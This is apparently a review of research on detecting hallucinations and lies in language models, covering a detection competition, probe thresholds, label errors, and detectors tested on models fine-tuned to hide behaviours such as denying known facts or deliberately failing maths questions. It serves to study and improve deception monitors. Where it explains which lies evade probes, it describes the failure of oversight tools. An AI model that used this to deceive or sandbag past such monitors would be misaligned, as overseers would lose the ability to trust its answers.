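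The size of the sampling error supports that decision. The printed balanced accuracies are consistent with 200 lies and 200 honest answers in each of the six combinations of dataset and model family. If those were the counts, the white-box mean of 0.945 has a standard error of about 0.005. Two submissions with a correlation of 0.8 would then have to differ by at least 0.006 for the difference to be statistically significant, before correcting for the number of submissions.

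To choose between methods, the team assembled a test set it called the gauntlet, with 6,168 examples from 28 sources, including factual lies, denials of knowledge, secrets and misreported work by AI agents. Methods can overfit to the gauntlet too, but a change is less likely to improve scores by chance on 28 kinds of data than on two.

On the last day, SAIN overtook EleutherAI on both tracks after a series of quick, small improvements, reaching about 0.97 on the white-box leaderboard and 0.95 on the black-box one. Its white-box lead of 0.025 is much larger than the sampling error of a single comparison, but in theory, making many small changes guided by visible scores can also inflate results on a reused test set.

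### The hidden test

The competition's page, Cadenza Labs and NDIF's *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), said that the ranking would use mean AUC over held-out datasets, so the public scores did not decide the winners. Nine independent teams were to produce the held-out datasets in advance. The organisers intended these to differ from the public data rather than be fresh samples of it. Their call for dataset makers, Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, asked for new and harder kinds of lie than those in Liars' Bench, the existing benchmark the contest built on.

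In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compared their own detectors with the 30 published entries. The hidden test had ten datasets of 154 to 400 rows, and they recomputed every entry's mean over the eight they could run. The top entry averaged 0.868, about 0.10 below the best public score. The paper ranks the entries without naming the teams, so it shows how far the top score fell but not whether SAIN or EleutherAI kept its rank.

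Simple selection could explain only a small part of that fall. Even if a team had scored 290 equally good variants on the public leaderboard and kept the best, the expected inflation would be about 0.01 at a correlation of 0.5. Feedback can inflate scores more, as in the voting attack, but nothing in EleutherAI's account resembles such an attack.

The differences between the hidden datasets point to distribution shift instead. On three of them, the best white-box entry had an AUC above 0.97, but on one based on Blood on the Clocktower, a bluffing game, the best reached only 0.610. A team that matched the best entry on each of the eight datasets would have averaged 0.901, still well below the top public score.

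The hidden datasets were not harder for every method. The organisers supplied a simple linear probe that averaged 0.644 on the public leaderboard. A similar probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions averaged 0.784 on the hidden data, which would have placed it fifth. The comparison is loose because the two probes may differ in training data and layer, but it suggests that repeated feedback had made the leading entries specialised in the public kinds of lie. Testing on new rows from the same two datasets would not reveal this.

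A third possible cause is that the official white-box runs did not apply the adapters for one model family. Adapters are small add-on weights, and many of the suspect models had been fine-tuned with them to lie. Whether the runs had applied them remained unclear after a correction to the starter code on 22 July. If they had not, detectors that rely on activations were reading those of a model that had not produced the lies.

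The organisers of another contest drew a firmer conclusion from weaker evidence. *SF20K Competition 2025* (2026) reports on a film-understanding contest in which 22 teams made 286 submissions. The team that led the main public leaderboard missed the top three on the private test, which used newly released films to guard against overfitting. The organisers concluded that this safeguard had worked. But the winner's accuracy rose from 49.0% on the public films to 65.7% on the private ones, so the two sets clearly differed in difficulty, and that difference could have reordered the teams without any overfitting.

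### Why the public leaders struggled with new lies

EleutherAI's main method had a judge model answer the user's question and then check the suspect's claims against its own knowledge. To test the limits of this method, the team asked Gemma 3, one of the suspect models, several hundred trivia questions five times each. The team kept 60 questions that Gemma 3 always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, then attached the same polite denial of knowing the answer to all 120. The denial was a lie only for the questions Gemma 3 always got right.

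Three judges separated the groups with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76, although the replies were identical. A judge's own ability to answer the question predicted the label better, with an AUC of about 0.82. Models trained on similar text tend to be able to answer the same questions, so a judge can guess whether the suspect model could answer. This works for trivia, but not for identifying a player's secret role in a bluffing game.

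EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes, and many that did well on the organisers' development data fell to chance on the public leaderboard. Some gave lies lower scores than honest answers. The team later ran five of its probes on the gauntlet, and each scored significantly below 0.5 on at least one dataset. Five probes and 28 datasets make 140 comparisons, so a few such results would be expected even if the probes were only guessing.

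Other reversals are too large for that explanation. On Gemma's answers, one of the organisers' probes had an AUC of 0.338 on Iris, six standard errors below 0.5, and 0.705 on Notus. One of Al Zami and colleagues' detectors scored 0.189 on a hidden dataset, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.23. These probes had found a real signal, but its relation to lying changed with the data. Reusing a test set does not produce this pattern, because a probe that had only fitted noise would score near 0.5 on new data.

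EleutherAI's final white-box entry used just one linear probe, and applied it only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no factual claims to check. The rest of the white-box signal came from showing the suspect model its own conversation and asking whether the reply was honest.

The organisers could separate the effect of reuse from that of distribution shift by running the submitted detectors unchanged on new rows made in the same way as Iris and Notus. A fall in scores on those rows would measure adaptive overfitting, and any further fall on the hidden datasets would measure the effect of the change in the kinds of lie. The test could use existing detectors such as Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe*, a public copy of one submitted detector's exact weights and threshold, with a checksum to show that they haven't changed.

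## Which gains in hallucination detection hold up?

Supervised probes have the best record when other researchers retest hallucination detectors. SAPLMA, a simple probe from 2023, still does about as well as newer probes. Many other published gains over baselines are too large to be sampling error, but they shrink or reverse when researchers change the labels, the datasets or the baseline implementations.

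### How the main detectors work

Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own answer:

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × Σ log pᵢ )

Here L is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. If every token has probability 0.5, perplexity is 2 regardless of length. Some detectors skip the averaging and use the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the pᵢ. At 0.9 per token, the product is 0.35 after 10 tokens and 0.04 after 30, so these detectors tend to flag long answers.

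Semantic entropy is −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of probability on sampled answers with meaning c. With ten equally likely answers, it is 0 if all ten mean the same, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if they all differ. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT both rely on self-consistency, so neither can catch a mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

EigenScore measures disagreement among several sampled answers using their activations instead of their text. It computes the covariance matrix of the activations and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues, which measure the spread along the matrix's main directions. A wider spread gives a higher score.

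Supervised probes such as SAPLMA train on answers labelled correct or hallucinated, which gives them information that the label-free methods above lack. MIND and HaloScope fall in between because they estimate the labels used to train their classifiers.

### Three new methods and their margins

PALE comes from a paper proposing a new method, while DRIFT and eRank come from two re-evaluations that also tested their own methods. The table compares some of their AUC leads with sampling error, estimated using the Hanley–McNeil formula and an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the two AUCs being compared. For PALE, the calculation also assumes equal numbers of true and false answers.

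| New method and test | Best rival | Lead in AUC | Test answers | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALE, TriviaQA, LLaMA | HaloScope, 0.761 | +0.040 | 2,490 | 0.018 |
| PALE, TruthfulQA, OPT | HaloScope, 0.678 | +0.064 | 204 | 0.071 |
| PALE, CoQA, LLaMA | Lexical similarity, 0.744 | −0.164 | 1,996 | 0.023 |
| DRIFT, HaluBench, Llama | SAPLMA, 0.911 | +0.004 | 100 or 500 | 0.059 or 0.026 |
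| eRank, NQ-Open, Mistral, word-overlap labels | EigenScore, 0.873 | +0.052 | 3,610 | 0.013 |
| eRank, NQ-Open, Mistral, model-judge labels | Semantic entropy, 0.729 | −0.051 | 3,610 | 0.017 |

Only DRIFT's AUC comes with a confidence interval, from 0.889 to 0.938.

PALE beats the best of its 11 baselines in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and nine of those leads exceed sampling error on these assumptions. If only a tenth of the answers were hallucinated, the lead needed to exceed sampling error could roughly double, but most of the nine would still be large enough. PALE's two losses are both on the LLaMA model, and they also exceed sampling error.

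The comparison was uneven, however. Li, Zhang and colleagues created training data by giving a commercial model the right answer to each question and asking it for a false one, while HaloScope had only unlabelled answers. None of the 11 baselines was a probe trained on labelled answers, which would have been the obvious comparison. The paper does report that PALE's distance score beat an ordinary classifier on all four datasets, which is better evidence for using that score.

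Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) acknowledge in *PARALLAX* that DRIFT's lead is far too small to count as a gain. DRIFT reads activations at four upper layers, takes the differences between every pair of layers, and trains a logistic regression on them. Across 12 language models, DRIFT and SAPLMA both average 0.879 on HaluBench, and SAPLMA leads on TruthfulQA by 0.706 to 0.669. A simpler version that concatenates the activations of three layers, without taking differences, beat DRIFT on TruthfulQA for all 12 models, so the differences seem to add nothing there.

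eRank is the most instructive case. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, adapted it from a measure of how many dimensions a set of activations effectively uses. Its lead of 0.052 was almost four times the smallest significant one. But those labels came from word overlap with a reference answer. When a language model judged the same answers instead, eRank fell behind semantic entropy by about as much as it had led EigenScore. A significance test takes the labels as given, so it can't detect this problem.

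### When a correct answer is too long

Many papers label answers with ROUGE-L, a score designed for summaries. It is based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, and it combines the fraction of the answer's words in that sequence with the fraction of the reference's words in it. Janiak and colleagues follow earlier work in treating an answer as hallucinated if the score is below 0.3.

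One of their examples asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model gives that year in a 12-word sentence that also names the author. Only one of the 12 words matches, so the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, this happens to every correct answer of six words or more. A wrong answer can also count as correct, as when "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

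Janiak and colleagues generated answers to about 11,600 questions from three datasets with two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. Mistral often ignored the instruction to be brief. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, only 7.8% of its answers counted as correct under ROUGE-L, compared with 39.0% under the judge.

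Three people assessed 200 of Mistral's answers to test whether ROUGE-L or the judge labelled them more accurately. The published results are consistent with a sample of 70 hallucinated and 130 correct answers. Both methods caught 67 of the 70 hallucinations, but ROUGE-L also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers, while the judge flagged 24. The judge was therefore right on 86.5% of the sample and ROUGE-L on 48.5%.

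The researchers oversampled cases where the two methods disagreed, so those percentages don't describe ordinary answers. An appendix describes every case in the sample as a disagreement, but that can't be right. If two yes-or-no labels always disagree, exactly one is correct each time, so their accuracies must add up to 100%. Here they add up to 135%, and the counts allow at most 130 disagreements. The judge was still clearly better, though it wrongly flagged almost a fifth of the correct answers.

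### What a fall of 45.9% means

The paper's best-known result is that detectors lose up to 45.9% of their performance under the judge's labels. This is a relative change, not a loss of 45.9 AUC points. Perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a loss of 0.268, and the paper divides that loss by the lower score. Dividing by the original score would give 31.5%. These are the results for Mistral on NQ-Open, where the largest falls occurred:

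| Detector | AUC, ROUGE-L labels | AUC, judge labels | Change in AUC | Relative change as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | −0.268 | −45.9% |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | −0.247 | −36.4% |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | −0.204 | −30.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | −0.107 | −14.7% |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | −0.300 | −47.2% |

Under ROUGE-L labels, simply counting the length of the answer beat every detector. It also fell the most when the labels changed.

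The typical effect was much smaller. Across six detectors, two models and three datasets, the median change in AUC was -0.065, and eight of the 36 AUCs rose. Semantic entropy's average AUC for Llama rose from 0.751 to 0.760. Putting five short example answers in the prompt also narrowed many of the gaps, probably because the models then wrote answers closer in form to the references.

PALE's appendix contains a similar reversal, although the paper's main labels come from a learned similarity score rather than ROUGE-L. On one dataset, perplexity's AUC for the LLaMA model fell from 0.785 to 0.531 when GPT-4o supplied the labels. PALE's fell only from 0.853 to 0.805, and PALE beat the appendix's three baselines on every test shown, so its advantage over them doesn't depend on the original labels.

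### Errors that detectors and labels share

Wrong labels do not always favour one detector over another. Suppose the labelling errors are unrelated to a detector's scores. Then

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

where a is the share of answers labelled hallucinated that are really correct, and b is the share labelled correct that are really hallucinated. If both are 10%, an AUC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.76 becomes 0.71. The order of the detectors stays the same.

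The ranking of detectors can change if the labels and a detector make the same mistakes. Suppose a dataset has 100 correct and 100 hallucinated answers, and half of each group are long. Using length to detect hallucinations then gives an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. If a faulty labelling method marks all 50 long correct answers as hallucinated, the "hallucinated" group has 100 long answers and 50 short ones, the "correct" group has 50 short ones, and the AUC of length rises to 0.83.

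Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight detectors across four models and four datasets, using seven ways of labelling answers. The ranking of the detectors changed with the labelling method. Four people assessed each of 450 answers, and labels from language models agreed with them best. ROUGE-L's usual combined score favoured short answers. ROUGE-L's agreement with people also depended heavily on the threshold for counting an answer as correct, and the best threshold differed between tasks.

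A judge can also share errors with a detector. If the same language model supplies the labels and forms part of the detector, its factual errors affect both. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

Even the best automatic judges sometimes disagree with human labels, too. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic hallucination measures with human labels on five sets of dialogue and question-answering responses. It used F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positives that the method flags, averaged over both classes. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.74, where guessing would score 0.50 to 0.56. A classifier trained on dialogue averaged 0.67, but scored only 0.49 on one dialogue set from another benchmark.

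Kulkarni and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that only GPT-4 agreed consistently with people. But their table can't be used to rank the measures directly, because they scored those with continuous outputs by the area under a precision–recall curve and the others by F1. Some of the apparent agreement between measures also came from uneven data. On two of the dialogue sets, two measures called every response a hallucination, yet they mostly agreed with better measures.

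### How good is answer length?

Two studies disagree about how well answer length detects hallucinations when a judge labels the answers. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last on average. In Janiak and colleagues' tests without example answers, the length of a single answer averaged 0.644 for Mistral, better than four of the six detectors, including perplexity at 0.570. The studies used different models, prompts and competing methods, so both results may be correct for their own settings.

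Janiak and colleagues go too far when they say length can match or exceed semantic entropy. They tried three measures: the length of one answer, the average length of several samples, and the standard deviation of those lengths. Even with the best of the three chosen separately for each test, semantic entropy does better in 10 of 12 comparisons under the judge's labels and ties in one. It does worse in the other by 0.007, well within sampling error.

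Length does provide some information about whether an answer is correct. With short example answers in the prompt, the models' wrong answers were usually longer than their right ones. When the researchers asked for detailed answers instead of brief ones, accuracy fell from about 70% to 60%, which suggests that longer answers give a model more room for error. But the detailed answers averaged about 197 tokens whether they were right or wrong, so a detector that relies on average length may fail when a developer changes the prompt.

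The researchers also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any facts. On NQ-Open, four repetitions raised the AUC under ROUGE-L labels from 0.852 to 0.964. Any paper that uses such labels should therefore include length as a baseline.

### A test of the test data

Hussain and Kantarcioglu raise the separate problem that some datasets contain clues to the correct label. In May 2026 they reported results for 22 methods on six datasets. They tested every method on Llama 3.3 70B, and a small selection on 11 other models using two datasets. Four of the datasets, including HaluEval, put a correct answer and a hallucinated one in the same prompt. A probe can then do well by learning differences in wording between the two kinds of answer.

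As a control, the researchers compared answer texts using only word frequencies, which gave an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They also had a model answer HaluEval's questions freely and retested DRIFT, whose AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

The fall in DRIFT's score is better evidence than the control. As printed, the control's formula compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer, so it gives one score per pair and could not tell the two answers apart. It also needs the reference answer, which a detector doesn't have in practice. Using the free answers avoids both problems, but it changes the difficulty of the task as well as removing the hint.

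The paper concludes that flaws in the datasets explain much of the field's reported progress, but its results support a narrower claim about datasets built like HaluEval. Many established methods, including SAPLMA (0.54) and MIND (0.48), scored near 0.5 on HaluEval despite the hint, so the hint can't have inflated their results there. The tests of PALE and those by Janiak and colleagues used answers the models wrote freely, so they didn't have this flaw.

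### Problems in PARALLAX itself

The paper's text and tables disagree on several important results:

| Result | Text or figure | Table |
|---|---|---|
| AUCs of all methods on RAGTruth | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Text control on HaluBench | About 0.50 | 0.77 |
| MIND and HaloScope on HaluBench | 0.49 to 0.62 | 0.67 for both |

The first discrepancy, which concerns RAGTruth, matters most. This dataset contains answers that models wrote from supplied documents, and the paper presents it as an unsolved benchmark. But the main table lists a score of 0.78 for a method that measures how activations vary between samples. That score is more than five standard errors above 0.5, even if only a fifth of the dataset was used for testing. Either the table contains an error or this method detects these hallucinations fairly well.

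The second discrepancy weakens the paper's main positive result. HaluBench is supposed to be free of wording clues, and DRIFT and SAPLMA both score 0.91 on it. If text alone is enough to score 0.77, much of their performance could come from wording.

Two of the paper's confidence intervals look too narrow for the test split it describes. A strict 80/20 split would leave 100 of HaluBench's 500 answers for testing. With 50 answers per class, DRIFT's AUC of 0.915 would have a standard error of 0.030 and an interval from about 0.86 to 0.97. The printed interval implies a standard error of about 0.0125, close to the 0.013 that all 500 answers would give. SAPLMA's interval on TruthfulQA is also about as narrow as the full dataset would allow.

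One harmless explanation is cross-validation, in which researchers train several probes and use each one to score the answers left out of its training data, so every answer gets a fair score. The intervals would then be about right, but the description of the split would be wrong. If the probes instead scored answers from their own training data, the AUCs would be too high. It is unclear from the May 2026 version which happened, and a separate table lists only 0.804 for DRIFT trained and tested on HaluBench.

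### Which advantages appear more than once?

*OpenHalDet* offers a check on these results because Li, Fang and colleagues had each model write its own answers and used GPT-4o mini to label them. Their 17 datasets include questions, summaries, mathematics, code and tool use. The main results cover four models and eight kinds of task, or 32 combinations. MIND came first in 13, SAPLMA in five, and PRISM, a supervised probe that adds a prompt about truthfulness, in five.

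The three re-evaluations overlap enough to compare several methods. In this table, the figures from Janiak and colleagues are averages over three datasets, scored against the judge's labels, with ranges across models and prompts. The *PARALLAX* figures are for Llama 3.3 on TruthfulQA and HaluBench. The *OpenHalDet* figures are ranges across four models for question answering.

| Method | Janiak and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Li, Fang and colleagues |
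|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity or average log-probability | 0.570–0.784 | 0.51, 0.56 | 0.666–0.760 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.712–0.773 | Not tested directly | 0.587–0.660 |
| EigenScore | 0.656–0.747 | 0.59, 0.50 | 0.594–0.645 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Not tested | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.626–0.737 |
| HaloScope | Not tested | 0.51, 0.67 | 0.566–0.609 |
| MIND | Not tested | 0.53, 0.67 | 0.754–0.784 |
| SAPLMA | Not tested | 0.75, 0.91 | 0.740–0.810 |

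SAPLMA is the only method here with a clear advantage in more than one re-evaluation. It was first or second in question answering for all four of *OpenHalDet*'s models, and among the best on both of the *PARALLAX* datasets in the table. One group read the last token's activations and the other normally averaged over the answer, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on one exact design.

Semantic entropy had the best average in three of the four combinations of model and prompt that Janiak and colleagues tested. In *OpenHalDet*, however, it trailed a simple measure of word overlap between samples for all four models. One possible reason is that *OpenHalDet* drew five samples per question and Janiak and colleagues drew ten, but the studies also used different models and data.

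MIND's results differ even more. Hussain and Kantarcioglu reimplemented it with their own rule for creating training labels, which may have weakened it. They also simplified HaloScope to a reconstruction error, whereas the *OpenHalDet* version trains a classifier. A low score for a reimplemented baseline doesn't show that the original method fails.

The two benchmarks have conflicting results on RAGTruth, where SAPLMA scored 0.46 in *PARALLAX* and 0.70 to 0.78 in *OpenHalDet*. *PARALLAX* used the dataset's existing answers, which people had labelled before Llama 3.3 came out, so its probes read a model's activations on text that the model hadn't written. In *OpenHalDet*, the probes read activations from the model that produced the answer. Those activations may carry more information about whether the answer was a guess.

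*OpenHalDet* used one random seed and one data split, and its main table has no confidence intervals. A fifth of TruthfulQA is about 163 answers, and with that many, an AUC of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.036. Differences of a few hundredths on a single small dataset could easily disappear with a new split.

The main table also contains more than 500 AUCs, and none is below 0.5, though many are only slightly above it. Detectors that were guessing would score below 0.5 about half the time. The most likely explanation is that the researchers reversed some scores after seeing the test labels, which would inflate the weakest results but have little effect on SAPLMA's high scores.

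SAPLMA's advantage also depends on having labelled answers similar to the ones it will check. *PARALLAX* reports no transfer results for SAPLMA, but it does report them for DRIFT, which performs about equally well. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.804 there, 0.595 on TruthfulQA and 0.522 on RAGTruth. One trained on RAGTruth scored 0.307 on HaluBench, far worse than guessing.

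## Which gains in deception detection hold up?

Probes are good at detecting lies that models are prompted to tell, and this result has held across dozens of models. Other gains are less secure. Several shrank when researchers corrected a threshold, tried a new kind of lie or checked the labels. Lies are harder to label correctly than hallucinations, because a false answer is a lie only if the model believed something else.

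### A threshold set on tokens

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a linear probe on a model's activations under honest and deceptive instructions. They reported a true positive rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute. They could match the published figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code.

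The probe scores each token, and a response's score is the average over its tokens. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless responses exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless responses and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on whole responses, the TPR on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

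The two thresholds can differ widely because long responses supply most of the tokens. Suppose there are 100 harmless responses. Ninety-five of them have 200 tokens each, with token scores between 0 and 0.2 and an average of 0.1. The other five have four tokens each, and their averages are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The short responses supply only 20 of the 19,020 tokens, so the pooled threshold falls among the tokens of the long ones, say just under 0.2. Now add ten lies that score 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.72, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95:

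| Threshold set on | Threshold | Harmless responses flagged | Lies flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled tokens | Just under 0.2 | 5 of 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.99 |
| Whole responses | 0.6 | 1 of 100 | 7 of 10 | 0.99 |

The mistake doesn't affect AUC because the order of the scores is the same in both rows. Pooling can also make a threshold too strict, since single tokens vary more than averages. In the replication, the TPR fell after the correction, so the original threshold must have been too low, with more than 1% of harmless responses exceeding it.

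The corrected probe still caught almost three quarters of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could shift the TPR a lot. Cooney and colleagues thank Bilal Chughtai, one of Goldowsky-Dill's co-authors, among others, for discussions and feedback.

### Lies on request and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues went on to compare four detectors:

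- Apollo, the linear probe described above
- DYL ("did you lie?"), their own probe, which asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its yes or no
- Unrelated Questions, a classifier that asks 50 yes/no questions on other subjects and uses the probabilities of the two answers
- a judge model that reads the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer

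The test for lies on request combined trivia questions with 64 prompts to be honest and 64 prompts to lie. It included only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Apollo, DYL and Unrelated Questions had median balanced accuracies of 0.84, 0.82 and 0.81.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. The weakest correlation has a p-value of 0.031, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests, and models from the same developer are not independent. The lack of a chain of thought in some weaker models can partly explain the judge's trend. Its three lowest scores, from 0.53 to 0.60, were on Llama 3.3 and two Gemma 3 models, which write no chain of thought and are near the bottom of the capability ranking.

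Lies that a model learns in training are closer to what developers fear, but a model trained to make a false statement may not be lying. It may have come to believe the statement, or produce it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available models with trained-in deception and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs attributed to them. Many of these models were built from Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably. For each of four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, Llama confessed on 7 or 8 of 40 questions, while two newer Qwen models confessed on at most one.

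They therefore trained 13 new models from those two Qwen models, each with a hidden behaviour, such as knowing the user's gender and denying it, or deliberately failing maths questions in English. For each behaviour, they described it in a system prompt, collected the model's responses and had another model edit them. They then removed the prompt and fine-tuned on the edited responses.

To verify the beliefs, they discarded any response whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also tested some beliefs indirectly, for example with a French translation in which the verb forms depend on the user's gender. The models used the trained gender in 60% of such tests on one base model and 78% on the other. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. These were the median results:

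| Detector | Balanced accuracy, requested lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, requested lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The near-chance balanced accuracies make the detectors look worse than they are. Each threshold flags 1% of responses to ordinary instructions, so a detector can rank lies above honest responses fairly well and still flag almost none of them. At an FPR of 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means a TPR of about 5%, but Apollo's AUC was 0.75.

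The claim that DYL kept the most signal also needs qualifying. By median AUC, Apollo and DYL ranked trained lies equally well, and DYL's advantage came from a threshold that transferred better.

Fine-tuning is not the only reason for the falls. When Cooney and colleagues gave one base model the gender prompt without fine-tuning, Apollo's balanced accuracy was still 0.50, while Unrelated Questions scored 0.51 and DYL scored 0.85. Apollo and Unrelated Questions therefore seem to fail on this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning, and only DYL's fall points to fine-tuning as the cause.

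The judge did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage here, because the researchers had kept only lies whose chain of thought showed the model's actual belief.

The starting figures in the table are also hard to reconcile with the paper's results for individual models. On the two base models, Apollo scored 0.95 and 0.84, DYL 0.93 and 0.88, and Unrelated Questions 0.76 and 0.80. The median of each pair differs from the one in the table for requested lies. The table's medians may come from running the requested-lies test on the fine-tuned models. The scores fall by a large amount whichever figures are right.

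More varied training data did not improve Apollo's detection of requested lies. Cooney and colleagues retrained it on instruction pairs that Natarajan and colleagues had designed to cover more kinds of deception. Its median balanced accuracy across 32 models went from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy fell on 19 models, rose on 10 and stayed the same on three. The comparison used one test set, and the pairs may still help on others.

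### One dataset, three verdicts

*Liars' Bench*, by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets. Like Aletheia's Quest, it defines a lie by comparison with what the model says without pressure. According to Al Zami and colleagues, probes trained on instruction pairs had balanced accuracies near 0.5 on most of these datasets, again at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary responses.

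One dataset shows how much that verdict depends on the layer and the measure. In it, the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it has shown it can answer. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B reads layer 20 and has an AUC of 0.12. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way at the middle layer and got an AUC of 0.936, but at the strict threshold it still flagged none of the 139 lies.

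Even an AUC of 0.936 is weak evidence that the probe detects lying. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers, so flagging every denial gives an AUC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the responses along 1,000 random directions in activation space, and the top 2.5% had AUCs of at least 0.926.

The next comparison used only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, the top 2.5% of random directions scored at least 0.733. A direction built to distinguish questions the model can answer from questions nobody can answer scored 0.793, with an interval from 0.728 to 0.852. It also beat nearly all random directions on Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. This is modest evidence that activations can reveal when a model falsely denies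 knowing an answer, even when its wording is identical to an honest reply.

### Would any change have helped as much?

The same researchers tested one of their own gains against random alternatives. They started from a published detector that needs no labelled lies. It computes a direction by taking a model's average activations when playing eight deceptive characters and subtracting its average activations when playing seven honest ones. The further a response's activations lie along this direction, the higher its score.

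Al Zami and colleagues added ten characters, four of whom deny things they know. On Llama, the mean AUC over five datasets rose from 0.798 to 0.899. The paired interval for this gain excludes zero, so sampling error doesn't explain it, but adding any ten characters might have helped.

To test whether their gain could be due to chance, they drew 35 characters at random from an unrelated collection. They formed random groups of eight and seven, built a direction from them, then added four characters to the first group and six to the second and measured the change in AUC. Over many random splits, the median change was −0.005, but about one in six gained at least 0.101 (p = 0.165). They concluded that their gain was within the range produced by adding characters to random groups.

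This test was very hard to pass. The published direction started at 0.798, so a perfect detector could have gained only 0.202. The 97.5th percentile of the random gains was 0.253, which is possible only for groups that started lower. A fairer test would add random characters to the published fifteen. The researchers tried adding ten characters chosen for being sycophantic or the opposite, and a related measure of performance across datasets fell slightly.

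The widened direction itself passed a better-matched test, which compared it with random directions built from groups of the same size. Its mean AUC was 0.899, well above the random directions' 97.5th percentile of 0.814. Deceptive characters therefore carry information about lies, but the ten additions have not been shown to help.

### What wrong labels do to an AUC

Cooney and colleagues checked the labels in another *Liars' Bench* dataset, which contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. A wrong answer under pressure counts as a lie if the model answers correctly without pressure. If the answer key is wrong, a model that switches to the true answer under pressure is labelled as lying. They had a model without refusal training check the answers. For Llama 3.3, it disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the responses labelled lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking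 model makes mistakes too, but manual spot checks of the source questions found a similarly high error rate.

If those disagreements are all random labelling errors, the formula given for hallucination labels puts a perfect detector's measured AUC at 0.765. Counting pairs shows why. Of 100 answers labelled as lies, 66 really are, and of 100 labelled honest, 87 really are, so a perfect detector would earn these points:

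| Answer labelled "lie" | Answer labelled "honest" | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Honest | 5,742 | 5,742 |
| Lie | Lie | 858 | 429 |
| Honest | Honest | 2,958 | 1,479 |
| Honest | Lie | 442 | 0 |

The total is 7,650 out of 10,000. A detector with a true AUC of 0.90 would score 0.71, so the gap between the two detectors would shrink from 0.10 to 0.05.

Systematic labelling errors can inflate an AUC, as they did for answer length, and can make a useless detector score higher than a useful one. Suppose half of 100 lies and half of 100 honest answers agree with the user, and the labelling method wrongly marks 40 of the 50 honest agreeing answers as lies. The measured AUC of a detector that responds only to agreement would rise from 0.5 to 0.74. The measured AUC of a real lie detector whose errors are unrelated to agreement would fall from 0.75 to 0.68.

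### Familiar and unfamiliar lies

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families. The examples covered 12 settings, including denying an ability, agreeing with a user's mistake and giving a false explanation for an answer. At first, the researchers labelled some answers as sycophantic if the model changed its answer after the user expressed an opinion, but models also change their answers at random. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with more information, about 25% of them changed. For one kind of sycophancy, 46% changed.

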